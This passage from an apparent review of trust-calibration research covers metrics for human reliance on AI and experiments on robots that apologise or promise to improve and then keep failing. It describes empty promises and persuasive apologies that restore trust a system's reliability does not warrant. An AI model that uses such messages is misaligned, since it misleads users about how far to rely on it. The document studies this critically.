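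Researchers should compare forecasts with the system's underlying reliability, unless they have fixed the exact number of correct answers in advance. A system that is right 60 percent of the time, independently on each answer, will get exactly six of the next ten right only about a quarter of the time. Someone who forecasts six will usually be wrong, even though six is the most likely result.

Gaps are also harder to interpret when reliability varies between groups. Ventura and colleagues divided their cases into five sets that differed in how well the AI did. The set people saw explained about 6 percent of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but on average about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between that trust and the benchmarks. The researchers infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the gap would vary between sets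 even if everyone gave the same rating, because the benchmarks differ. If participants had tracked the AI's accuracy closely, the set should have explained more of the variation in trust and less of the variation in the gap.

They also report that calibration did not improve with experience, but this conclusion rests on trust ratings alone because their statistical models of calibration over the 15 cases did not produce reliable results. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had little opportunity to learn how often the AI was right.

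### Forecasts for individual outputs

A forecast for the next ten answers can show whether people expect the right number of errors, but not whether they know which answers will be wrong. To measure that, researchers have to ask people how likely each individual answer is to be right.

Researchers can then draw a calibration curve by grouping the system's answers by the participant's forecast and plotting the percentage in each group that were right. When a well-calibrated person says 70 percent, the system is right about 70 percent of the time, so their curve follows the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal indicates overtrust. Drawing a curve takes many forecasts, and pooling participants to get enough may hide individual errors, because one person's overtrust can cancel out another's undertrust.

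The Brier score reduces the same data to a single number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. To calculate it, a researcher counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, subtracts that value from the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the squares. Lower scores are better. Exaggerating in either direction makes a person's expected score worse, so people who want a low score have a reason to report what they believe.

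Allan Murphy, who studied weather forecasters' probabilities with Robert Winkler, showed that the score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the curve lies from the diagonal. (Murphy called this part "reliability", meaning the reliability of the forecasts, not how often the system is right.) Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right. If it is right 60 percent of the time, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

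Suppose half the questions are easy, and this system is right on 80 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. Four people make forecasts.

| Forecasts | Average signed gap | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always 80% | +20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 80% on easy, 40% on hard questions | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% on easy, 50% on hard questions | +10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

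The first person has no average gap, but they also show no discrimination because they have the same expectation for every answer. The last person overtrusts the system by 10 points but still gets a better score because they know which answers to doubt. A study that reported only the average gap would reverse their ranking.

Repair messages can affect the parts of the score differently. A general apology or promise may raise every forecast by the same amount, which changes calibration error but not resolution. The kitchen robot in Karli and colleagues' study explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour. Someone who understood this could lower their forecast for a mushroom next to a sausage and raise it for a tomato, which would improve resolution if the explanation was true. People can still make bad decisions with good forecasts, so researchers also score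 whether people follow the system in each case.

### Following changes in reliability

Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor if a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. It is related to resolution in the Brier score, but it concerns levels of capability rather than individual answers. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A driver who trusts a navigation app's arrival times but not its information about closed bridges has high functional specificity. Their temporal specificity is high if their trust falls when a snowstorm makes the app less reliable and recovers when the roads clear.

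Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) turned similar ideas into measures in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* Their participants screened X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid whose reliability changed during the task. "Perceptual accuracy" was how closely a person's estimate of the aid's reliability matched the actual figure at a given time. "Perceptual sensitivity" was how well the estimates followed changes in reliability, and "trust sensitivity" was how well trust ratings followed those changes.

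Sensitivity measures work with ordinary trust ratings, because a correlation does not require both variables to be in the same unit. But forecasts can correlate perfectly with reliability and still have large errors. If a system's reliability rises from 40 to 55 to 70 percent, someone who forecasts 70, 85 and 100 percent gets a correlation of 1 while overtrusting it by 30 points each time. Someone who forecasts 10, 55 and 100 percent also gets a correlation of 1, although their forecasts change three times as much as the reliability does. Merritt and colleagues caution that people with high trust sensitivity may overreact to changes.

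They expected all three measures to predict how well people did the screening task. Only perceptual accuracy did, which favours measuring the gap directly. But the three measures together explained less than a tenth of the differences in performance. This suggests that knowing how reliable an aid is helps people only to a limited extent, perhaps because it does not tell them which bags the aid has got wrong.

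### How studies have measured calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 with human participants that tried to calibrate trust and related it in some way to what the system could do. Only two were about medicine. Many other medical papers were excluded because they tried to raise trust regardless of the system's capabilities.

The most common method in the 96 papers was to compare ratings of a more reliable system with ratings of a less reliable one, and count higher trust in the better system as calibration. This shows that people can tell the systems apart, but they may still misjudge both. If people expect 90 percent accuracy from a system that achieves 80 percent, and 75 percent from one that achieves 50 percent, they rank the systems correctly but overtrust both. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against relative measures for this reason. They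 prefer correlations, which have the weaknesses described above.

Eighteen papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers worked out how many images a person should delegate given the aid's reliability, so delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. The standard is clear, but someone may delegate too much to save work, whatever they think of the aid. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers regard calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but use largely the same measures for both. An experimenter who measures only behaviour therefore cannot tell whether a repair message changed what people believe about the system.

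Another approach is to ask people whether their trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did this because it had no data on how well the systems performed. But people who overtrust a system usually think they trust it the right amount, or they would trust it less. A persuasive but empty apology could make people more confident that their trust is justified while widening the gap between their trust and the system's reliability.

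*Trust in automated vehicles* defends a looser standard, arguing that assessing the balance between trust and capability offers more insight into how and why people use automation than measuring that balance objectively. One of its examples of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because they expect a takeover request. Such observations can show what a driver understands about the car, which a single percentage cannot. But the paper's example of poor calibration is someone who distrusts a car that drives safely, and a researcher needs evidence of the car's safety to make that judgement.

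### Which reliability is the standard?

A gap measure needs a figure for the system's reliability, but there is more than one candidate when reliability changes during an experiment. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI's accuracy went from 80 to 20 and back to 80 percent in phases of ten trials, so it ended with a current reliability of 80 percent but a cumulative reliability of 60 percent.

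Probability theory can show what someone should expect after seeing such a record. Assume that they know which answers were right, which Pareek and colleagues' participants often did not, and that at first they consider every level of reliability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If reliability stays constant and each answer is independent of the others, the best estimate of the chance that the next answer is right is:

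expected accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

The table compares someone who counts every answer with someone who starts afresh in each phase.

| After | Right answers in total | Counting all answers | Counting only the current phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 trials | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30 trials | 18 of 30 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

At the end, the person who counts every answer undertrusts the AI by 21 points, measured against its current reliability of 80 percent. But their reasoning is sound if they have no reason to think the AI has changed. A gap between forecast and current reliability can therefore mean that people judged the evidence badly or that the evidence was misleading. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also comparing forecasts with what the evidence supported.

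Someone with good reason to believe that engineers had replaced the AI before the last phase should start afresh and reach 0.75. A true repair message can provide that reason. It is then evidence about reliability and can change the right forecast even before the system gives another answer. A person who had noticed the collapse in the second phase and expected 25 percent accuracy should return to 50 percent on learning that the AI is new, because that is the expected accuracy of an unknown system under a uniform prior. Someone who had counted all 20 answers and was already at 50 percent should keep that forecast at first, but learn faster from the answers that follow.

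How much a message should change a forecast depends on the message's credibility. Someone who at first sees a 50% chance that the AI is new should forecast about 0.68 after the last phase, between the two estimates in the table. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) makes the similar but more general point that how accurately people judge a system depends partly on whether the cues available to them are relevant to its trustworthiness. Proof that engineers have replaced a faulty model is relevant to reliability, but a robot's sad face is relevant only if robots that look sad make fewer mistakes afterwards.

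People do not always follow either standard. In one experiment covered by Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, people who saw a system drop from perfect reliability to 80 percent considered it less reliable than people who had seen 80 percent throughout. Current reliability was the same for both groups, and the first group had seen the better overall record, so neither standard explains the lower rating. They may have expected the decline to continue. When reliability increased, perceptions lagged behind, as they should if people count the earlier errors too. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found that some people's trust does not follow the pattern probability theory predicts. These people include a group the paper calls "disbelievers", who were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector blindly.

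Whether trust looks calibrated also depends on which errors the benchmark counts. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with the skin-lesion AI's accuracy, its recall (the share of melanomas it caught), and its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were correct). Questionnaire scores did not differ significantly from recall in four of the five groups, but they matched the accuracy participants had experienced in only one. Trust in individual predictions matched experienced accuracy in all five. The same people can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on the measure and the benchmark, so researchers who choose the benchmark after seeing the data can make almost any repair look warranted.

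## Measures of whether people rely on the right outputs

A person can follow a system as often as it is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 yes/no decisions and is right 60 times, and a person follows it 60 times. At best, they follow all the right advice, reject all the wrong advice and get all 100 decisions right. At worst, they follow all 40 pieces of wrong advice and only 20 of the right ones, and get 20 decisions right. Someone who picked 60 pieces of advice to follow at random would get about 52 right. Compliance is 60 percent in all three cases, so measuring compliance alone would not distinguish them.

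People's forecasts for individual answers show which ones they doubt. To find out whether people act on those doubts, researchers have to compare each decision with the correct answer.

### Counting both kinds of error

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The simplest measures are the rates of these two errors:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

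under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

The person who chose at random has an over-reliance rate of 60 percent and an under-reliance rate of 40 percent. Researchers need both figures, because anyone can avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything and avoid under-reliance by accepting everything.

Two other common measures ignore whether the system was right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both in a study of logic questions:

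agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice ÷ answers that at first differed from it

The agreement fraction is similar to compliance, but it includes answers that people would have given anyway. If a person and an AI both recognise a cat, their agreement isn't evidence that the person relied on the AI. The switch fraction excludes such cases, but it can rise after an apology either because people correct more of their own mistakes or because they adopt more of the system's mistakes.

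### Comparing first and final answers

To calculate a switch fraction, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice, so they have each person answer alone, see the advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists developed this design, called the "judge-advisor system", to study how people use advice from each other.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that AI researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI. Suppose two doctors miss a cancer after an AI has missed it. One would have found the cancer without the AI, and the other would have missed it anyway. The over-reliance rate counts both as the same error, even though the AI misled only the first doctor.

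The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer only | Schemmer and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
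| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because a person whose first answer matches the advice does not have to choose between them. They use the first four to calculate two scores:

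relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

If a person gives 20 wrong first answers when the advice is right, and corrects 12 of them, their relative AI reliance is 60 percent. If they also give ten right first answers when the advice is wrong, and keep seven, their relative self-reliance is 70 percent. A message that only makes them more willing to follow the system should raise the first score and lower the second, whereas a message that helps them recognise errors can raise one score without lowering the other.

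The scores miss one possible effect of a repair message. Someone who trusts a system again may stop double-checking when it agrees with them, and fail to notice that both are wrong. Neither score includes this case, which is in the seventh row of the table.

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their scores with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was right for half of the reviews. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the advice.

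| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw the highlighting corrected more of their mistakes, a difference that the trust ratings alone did not show. Their accuracy rose by about 2.5 points after they received the advice, while the other group's fell by about 1.6.

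Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did not simply make people follow more advice, because that would have caused a significant drop in relative self-reliance. But the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and their data are compatible with a drop in relative self-reliance of up to about ten points.

They also read the first group's 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. However, that group followed 30 percent of the right advice that contradicted them and 28 percent of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Their high relative self-reliance mostly reflects a habit of sticking with their first answer. A participant who has lost all trust in a robot after a failure will get a perfect score on this measure because they reject all its advice, right or wrong.

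### Different scores for the same decisions

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, treat reliance as a question of how far a technology dominates its users and whether that helps or harms them. Researchers call this the dominance view. It gives names to all eight combinations in the table, and its two main scores are odds ratios. The one for automation bias concerns right first answers that met wrong advice:

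automation bias = [*g* ÷ (*N* − *g*)] ÷ [*k* ÷ (*N* − *k*)]

Here *g* is how many of those answers people gave up, *k* is how many they kept, and *N* is the total number of decisions. A value above 1 means that, after wrong advice, people gave up more right answers than they kept. The other ratio covers wrong first answers and compares the mistakes people stuck to with the mistakes they corrected.

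In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) observe that these ratios measure the same effects as Schemmer and colleagues' scores. For example, automation bias is above 1 exactly when relative self-reliance is below 50 percent. They prefer the percentages because these are easier to calculate and interpret.

The ratios also depend on how many decisions an experiment includes. If someone keeps 15 right answers and gives up 5, their relative self-reliance is 75 percent regardless of the number of decisions. But their automation bias is 0.30 with 100 decisions and 0.24 with 40.

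Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied a newer version of the dominance view to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81 percent of the time. But in the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice were almost seven times the odds that they corrected it. The agreement rate does not show this, because it includes cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start.

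Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Ten judged reliance only from the advice and the final answer, which the paper calls the traditional view. Ten others used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used the dominance view. Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies, although it doesn't show how people used the advice.

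Thirteen of the 22 studies reported over-reliance rates, and five of those did not report under-reliance rates. An intervention that made people reject every output would look like a complete success if judged only by the over-reliance rate.

Measures with the same name can be defined differently. Raees and Papangelis list a version of the over-reliance rate that divides only the number of right answers people gave up because of the advice by the number of all initial disagreements. Campagner and colleagues describe Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness of reliance" as a score that can only be 0 or 1, but Schemmer and colleagues define it as the pair of percentages. Readers comparing two experiments therefore have to check the formulas first.

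Most of the studies also measured reliance in one-off interactions, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers know less about how reliance changes as people use a system. Trust repair experiments study those changes.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

A repair message can change how well people tell right advice from wrong, or how readily they follow advice in general. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen, where an operator who reports every flicker will find all the aircraft but also raise many false alarms.

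Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing, and that right advice seems more convincing on average. A person follows advice that is convincing enough to pass some threshold. Discrimination, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages for right and wrong advice. The response criterion, *c*, describes where the threshold lies. Researchers calculate both from the share of right advice that a person follows (*H*, for hits) and the share of wrong advice (*F*, for false alarms):

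*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. If a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, *d′* is 0. *c* is negative if they lean towards following advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

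Suppose a person again makes 100 yes/no decisions with advice from a system that is right 60 times. After a failure, they follow 60 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice. The system then either apologises or gives a useful explanation of when it tends to fail, but its reliability does not change.

| | Before the message | After an apology | After a useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
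| Right advice followed | 36 of 60 (60%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 16 of 40 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Compliance | 52% | 79% | 63% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Response criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.78 | −0.26 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 63 | 79 |

The apology increased compliance much more than the explanation did, but the explanation led to more correct decisions. The apology lowered the person's threshold for following advice without changing their discrimination, or ability to tell right advice from wrong. They followed 15 more pieces of right advice and 12 more pieces of wrong advice, a net gain of three correct decisions. After the explanation, they followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong, for a gain of 19 correct decisions.

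The apology still helped, because it brought this person almost exactly to the best threshold. They had been too cautious, and restoring their willingness to follow advice corrected that. With a *d′* of 0.51 and advice that is right 60 percent of the time, no threshold produces more than about 63 correct decisions on average, so to do any better they would have to learn to recognise wrong advice.

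The same apology does harm if the system is less reliable. Suppose the advice is right only 40 times out of 100 and the percentages of right and wrong advice followed stay the same. The person now makes 60 correct decisions before the message, 52 after the apology and 76 after the explanation. The apology makes them follow ten more pieces of right advice and 18 more pieces of wrong advice. With separate rates for right and wrong advice, the earlier formula for correct judgements becomes:

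correct decisions = right advice × *H* + wrong advice × (1 − *F*)

This apology raises *H* by 25 points and *F* by 30, so it helps only if the advice is right more than about 55 percent of the time.

Counting correct decisions treats following wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm, the apology does more harm than good even at 60 percent reliability, because the 12 added cases of following wrong advice outweigh the 15 avoided cases of rejecting right advice.

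*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 percent) and without them (40 percent), and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### The cost of following the wrong advice

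Error rates can support opposite conclusions about whether people should rely on a system more or less. Suppose advice is right 90 times out of 100, and a person rejects it five times when it is right and accepts it eight times when it is wrong. Most of their errors are over-reliance, which suggests that they should follow the system less. But they make 87 correct decisions and would have made 90 by following it every time, which suggests that they should follow it more.

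*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in earlier research. To resolve it, the framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. This separates losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases.

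Consider 100 yes/no cases in which a person's first answer differs from the advice. Half are of a kind the system handles well, and its advice is right in 45 of those 50. In the other half, it is right in only 15. The person could get 60 cases right by always following the advice, or 40 by always keeping their first answer. An ideal decision-maker would follow the advice only in the first half and get 80 right, 20 more than by always following it.

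Suppose the person follows the advice 70 times, in 40 cases of the first kind and 30 of the second. On average, they get 60 right, which is 20 fewer than the ideal. Someone who followed the advice 70 times but chose those cases as well as possible would follow it in all 50 cases of the first kind and 20 of the second, and would get 72 right on average. So of the 20 lost correct decisions, eight are due to following the advice too often and 12 to following it in the wrong cases.

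Guo and colleagues divide these losses by what choosing well is worth, which is 20 decisions in the example:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best score at the person's rate of following) ÷ value of choosing well

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate of following − actual score) ÷ value of choosing well

The person has a reliance loss of 40 percent and a discrimination loss of 60 percent. If an apology persuaded them to follow the advice 90 times, the best score they could achieve with perfect discrimination would be 64, down from 72 at their earlier rate of compliance.

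Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. They suspected that explanations had failed to improve performance because they caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A message that raised or lowered their overall trust could therefore have helped only slightly.

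In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers. In such an experiment, almost any repair message that increases compliance will also increase accuracy, but that would not show that the message is safe to use with a less accurate system.

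The ideal decision-maker is hard to simulate when every case is a different text, because researchers cannot observe how often the advice is right for each one. Treating each outcome as predictable makes the ideal score too high, so people's losses look too large. Guo and colleagues did this for their main results, but they report the same conclusions from a stricter benchmark that groups similar cases. Their method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the system's, which doesn't fit tasks where people can settle on an answer in between, such as estimating a price.

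### Small numbers, first answers and luck

All these measures depend on how people respond to wrong advice, and most experiments include little of it. He et al. gave participants six questions before a tutorial and six after it, with wrong advice on two questions in each set. A participant's relative self-reliance for one set can therefore only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and it is undefined if their first answers to both questions were wrong. In the final phase of Pareek et al.'s experiment, the AI mislabelled only one or two of the ten pictures. Campagner et al. warn that scores based only on disagreements have wide margins of error for this reason. Discrimination is also unstable, because *d′* is infinite if someone follows all the right advice, so researchers have to adjust the counts before they can calculate it.

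Pooling everyone's decisions provides more data but gives some people more weight than others. In an example by Casolin and colleagues, two participants each make one mistake. The first ignores the correct advice and the second follows it, so their pooled relative AI reliance is 50 percent. If the second participant instead makes two mistakes and corrects both, the pooled score rises to 67 percent, although neither person has become more willing to take advice.

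Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each person and average the scores. But a person who never disagrees with the AI has no score, so the researchers assign 50 percent, which pulls the average towards the middle.

The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to decide before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to predict first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately.

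A repair message might therefore seem safer in a two-step experiment than it would be in ordinary use, where people don't have to give their own answer first. For example, someone escaping from a fire would not write down their preferred exit before looking at a guide robot. Over-reliance rates and signal detection do not require first answers, so researchers could collect first answers from only one group and check whether the other group behaves differently.

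People's first answers can still help explain why they reject advice. He et al. found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. An apology from the AI does not correct that overestimate, even if the resulting under-reliance looks like lost trust.

The scores also vary with task difficulty. Harder questions produce more wrong first answers, which leaves more cases where people can benefit from right advice and fewer where they can resist wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis add that people without expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. If the questions after an apology are harder than those before it, people may follow the system more because they are struggling, and researchers will wrongly attribute the increase to the apology. He et al. used a pilot study to choose two sets of questions of similar difficulty, and a trust repair experiment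 would need to match the questions before and after the message in the same way.

Finally, the outcome of a decision doesn't always show whether the decision was good. In the example with two kinds of cases, the advice is right in 45 of the 50 cases that the system handles well. A person with no further information should follow it in all 50, but five of those decisions will count as errors in the over-reliance rate. Someone who rejects the advice on a whim in one of those five cases will get credit for appropriate reliance.

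Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. Guo and colleagues cite this distinction and judge the strategy by asking which choice had the better chance of success given what the person could know. Over hundreds of decisions, the two standards may rank people similarly because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. But in Robinette and colleagues' virtual office, each person decided only once whether to follow the robot during the alarm, so whether they got out is weak evidence of whether they chose well.

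## Experiments in which the system keeps failing after the repair

If a system fails as often after an apology as before it, better performance cannot justify any trust that the apology restores. The clearest case is an empty promise, in which a system says it will improve and then doesn't. Albayram, Jensen and colleagues (2020) studied such promises in *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair*. Other researchers have had robots apologise, explain or promise after one failure and then fail again. These experiments come closest to testing for unwarranted repair, but they mostly compare trust after one message with trust after another, or with earlier trust, rather than with the robot's reliability.

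### Three wrong boxes in ten

Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, had 164 people work online with a robot in a virtual factory. The robot picked up ten boxes, one at a time. Participants compared the number on each box with one on a screen and approved or rejected the box. The robot brought three wrong boxes and gave the same kind of message after each: an apology, a denial, an explanation ("I see, that was the wrong serial number") or a promise ("I'll do better next time and get the right box"). Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a robot arm.

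Earlier work suggested that automation improves performance only if it is right more than 67 percent of the time, so the researchers set the robot's reliability at 70 percent, just high enough to be worth using. After the last box, participants rated the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence (its concern for them).

Ratings of ability did not differ significantly between message types. They should not have differed, since all the robots were equally able, but with about 40 people per message the experiment could have missed a small difference. People rated the robot most benevolent when it made a promise, significantly more so than when it gave an explanation or a denial, even though it had broken the promise twice by then.

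This is probably the 2021 experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues' survey covers. Every group received a message, and there were no ratings from before the failures, so the experiment can only show that some messages did better than others.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, asked whether messages can restore trust completely after repeated failures. According to the University of Michigan's press release *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023), 240 people took part, and after three failures none of the four messages had fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, or its perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore its perceived benevolence, the belief that it meant well. Denials worked worst throughout.

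In the press release, the researchers treat the missing trust as a loss and do not consider that people who had seen three failures might have been right to trust the robot less. Robert worries that workers will bypass a robot they don't trust and perform worse. Esterwood advises that robots master a new task before they try to repair trust, because otherwise they may lose it for good. That advice would also prevent unwarranted repairs.

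A later version of the box task, with 400 participants, added two comparison groups. In one, the robot made no mistakes, and in the other, it made the usual three but said nothing about them. Participants rated their trust before and after the third, sixth and ninth boxes, the ones that the faulty robots got wrong. At all three points, the change in trust was more negative with the silent, faulty robot than with the perfect one, so the ratings did respond to reliability.

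Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of feelings such as fear or joy. Apologies and denials worked better on those who gave higher ratings, although the robot got seven boxes in ten right whatever they thought. The researchers warn that if a robot cannot do better, an effective message will lead people to trust it when they should not. However, they measured how much trust changed, not whether it ended up too high.

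### How far trust should fall

The formula for expected accuracy under a uniform prior gives a rough idea of how trust should have changed in that version of the task, assuming people started with no opinion about the robot and noticed every wrong box.

| Wrong box | Expected accuracy before it | Expected accuracy after it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 75.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 |
| Sixth | 71.4% | 62.5% | 8.9 |
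| Ninth | 70.0% | 63.6% | 6.4 |

An ideal observer would not return to 75 percent either, because by the end they know that the robot makes mistakes regularly, and before the third box they had seen none.

Each failure also matters less than the one before, because it adds less to what the observer already knows. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal cite *Robot Broken Promise* as finding that trust falls most sharply after the first failure. Someone learning a constant failure rate would show the same pattern, so it does not by itself show that people become more forgiving.

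People whose trust has fallen may still be poorly calibrated, however. Suppose three people expect the 70 percent reliable robot to be right 95 percent of the time. After three failures and three apologies, one expects 80 percent, one 70 percent and one 50 percent. All three have lost trust and none has fully regained it, but the first still overtrusts the robot by 10 points and the last now undertrusts it by 20. The main result of *Three Strikes* is consistent with any of these responses.

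### Broken promises and repeated apologies

When a robot breaks a promise, people learn that it has failed again and that its statements about its own future are not very reliable. In *Robot Broken Promise*, an online study by Birthe Nesset and colleagues, the failures were mismatches between a robot's words and its body movements, such as saying "left" while pointing right. After a failure, the robot gave a general apology, either alone or with an addition such as a warning or a promise.

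The greater loss of trust after a broken promise could be justified if it reflects doubt about the robot's next promise. But it would be an overreaction if people expected more failures from this robot than from one that had failed just as often and only apologised. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a single trust score. Nor can they use it to explain why the robot in the box experiment got its best benevolence ratings for a promise that it kept breaking. Those participants may have given it credit for trying, and could still have expected it to fail again.

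*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) tested repair messages over a much longer series of failures. In a simulation, 74 students played taxi drivers and chose customers with the help of an automated aid. Each student completed two blocks of 200 trials. The aid failed in 40 trials per block, and after every failure it either apologised or denied responsibility. The messages described the failures as incompetence in one block and as a lack of integrity in the other. Students rated their trust after each block.

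The aid was right 80 percent of the time in both blocks, but apologies repaired trust better when the messages blamed incompetence rather than a lack of integrity. The difference may be justified, because an aid that admits to a lack of integrity may deserve less trust for reasons other than its accuracy. After 200 trials, the students could have given a good estimate of how often the aid was right. Quinn collected ratings of its competence, integrity and usefulness, among other things, but these don't show whether the students knew how often it failed.

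An estimate would also have shown whether apologies changed how reliable the aid seemed. Quinn cites research by Spain and Madhavan in which users perceived polite automation as more reliable. If 80 apologies have the same effect, they could make people judge a system's reliability less accurately, even though they have watched it for 400 trials.

### A delivery robot that was not worth sending

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, robots sometimes assured people that a failure would not happen again. The robots succeeded with a probability of 75 percent in all 60 trials, whether or not they had given this assurance. But each trial introduced a robot with a new name, so participants never saw whether a robot that gave the assurance failed again. If staff had cleaned one robot's camera lens, participants had little reason to expect the next robot to perform better.

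The study recruited 19 people and analysed data from 16. In each trial, they could send the robot to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steer it there themselves, and then they had to count coloured shapes. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and delivering by hand always earned 30. These numbers show how reliable the robot had to be to deserve being sent:

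average points for sending the robot = 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5

Participants therefore lost 17.5 points on average each time they sent the robot instead of delivering by hand. Sending it would have been the better choice only if it succeeded more than about 87 percent of the time. Participants were told to maximise their score, and anyone doing so should have trusted the robot too little to use it. A participant might still have sent it to avoid the work of steering, particularly since everyone received the same $12.

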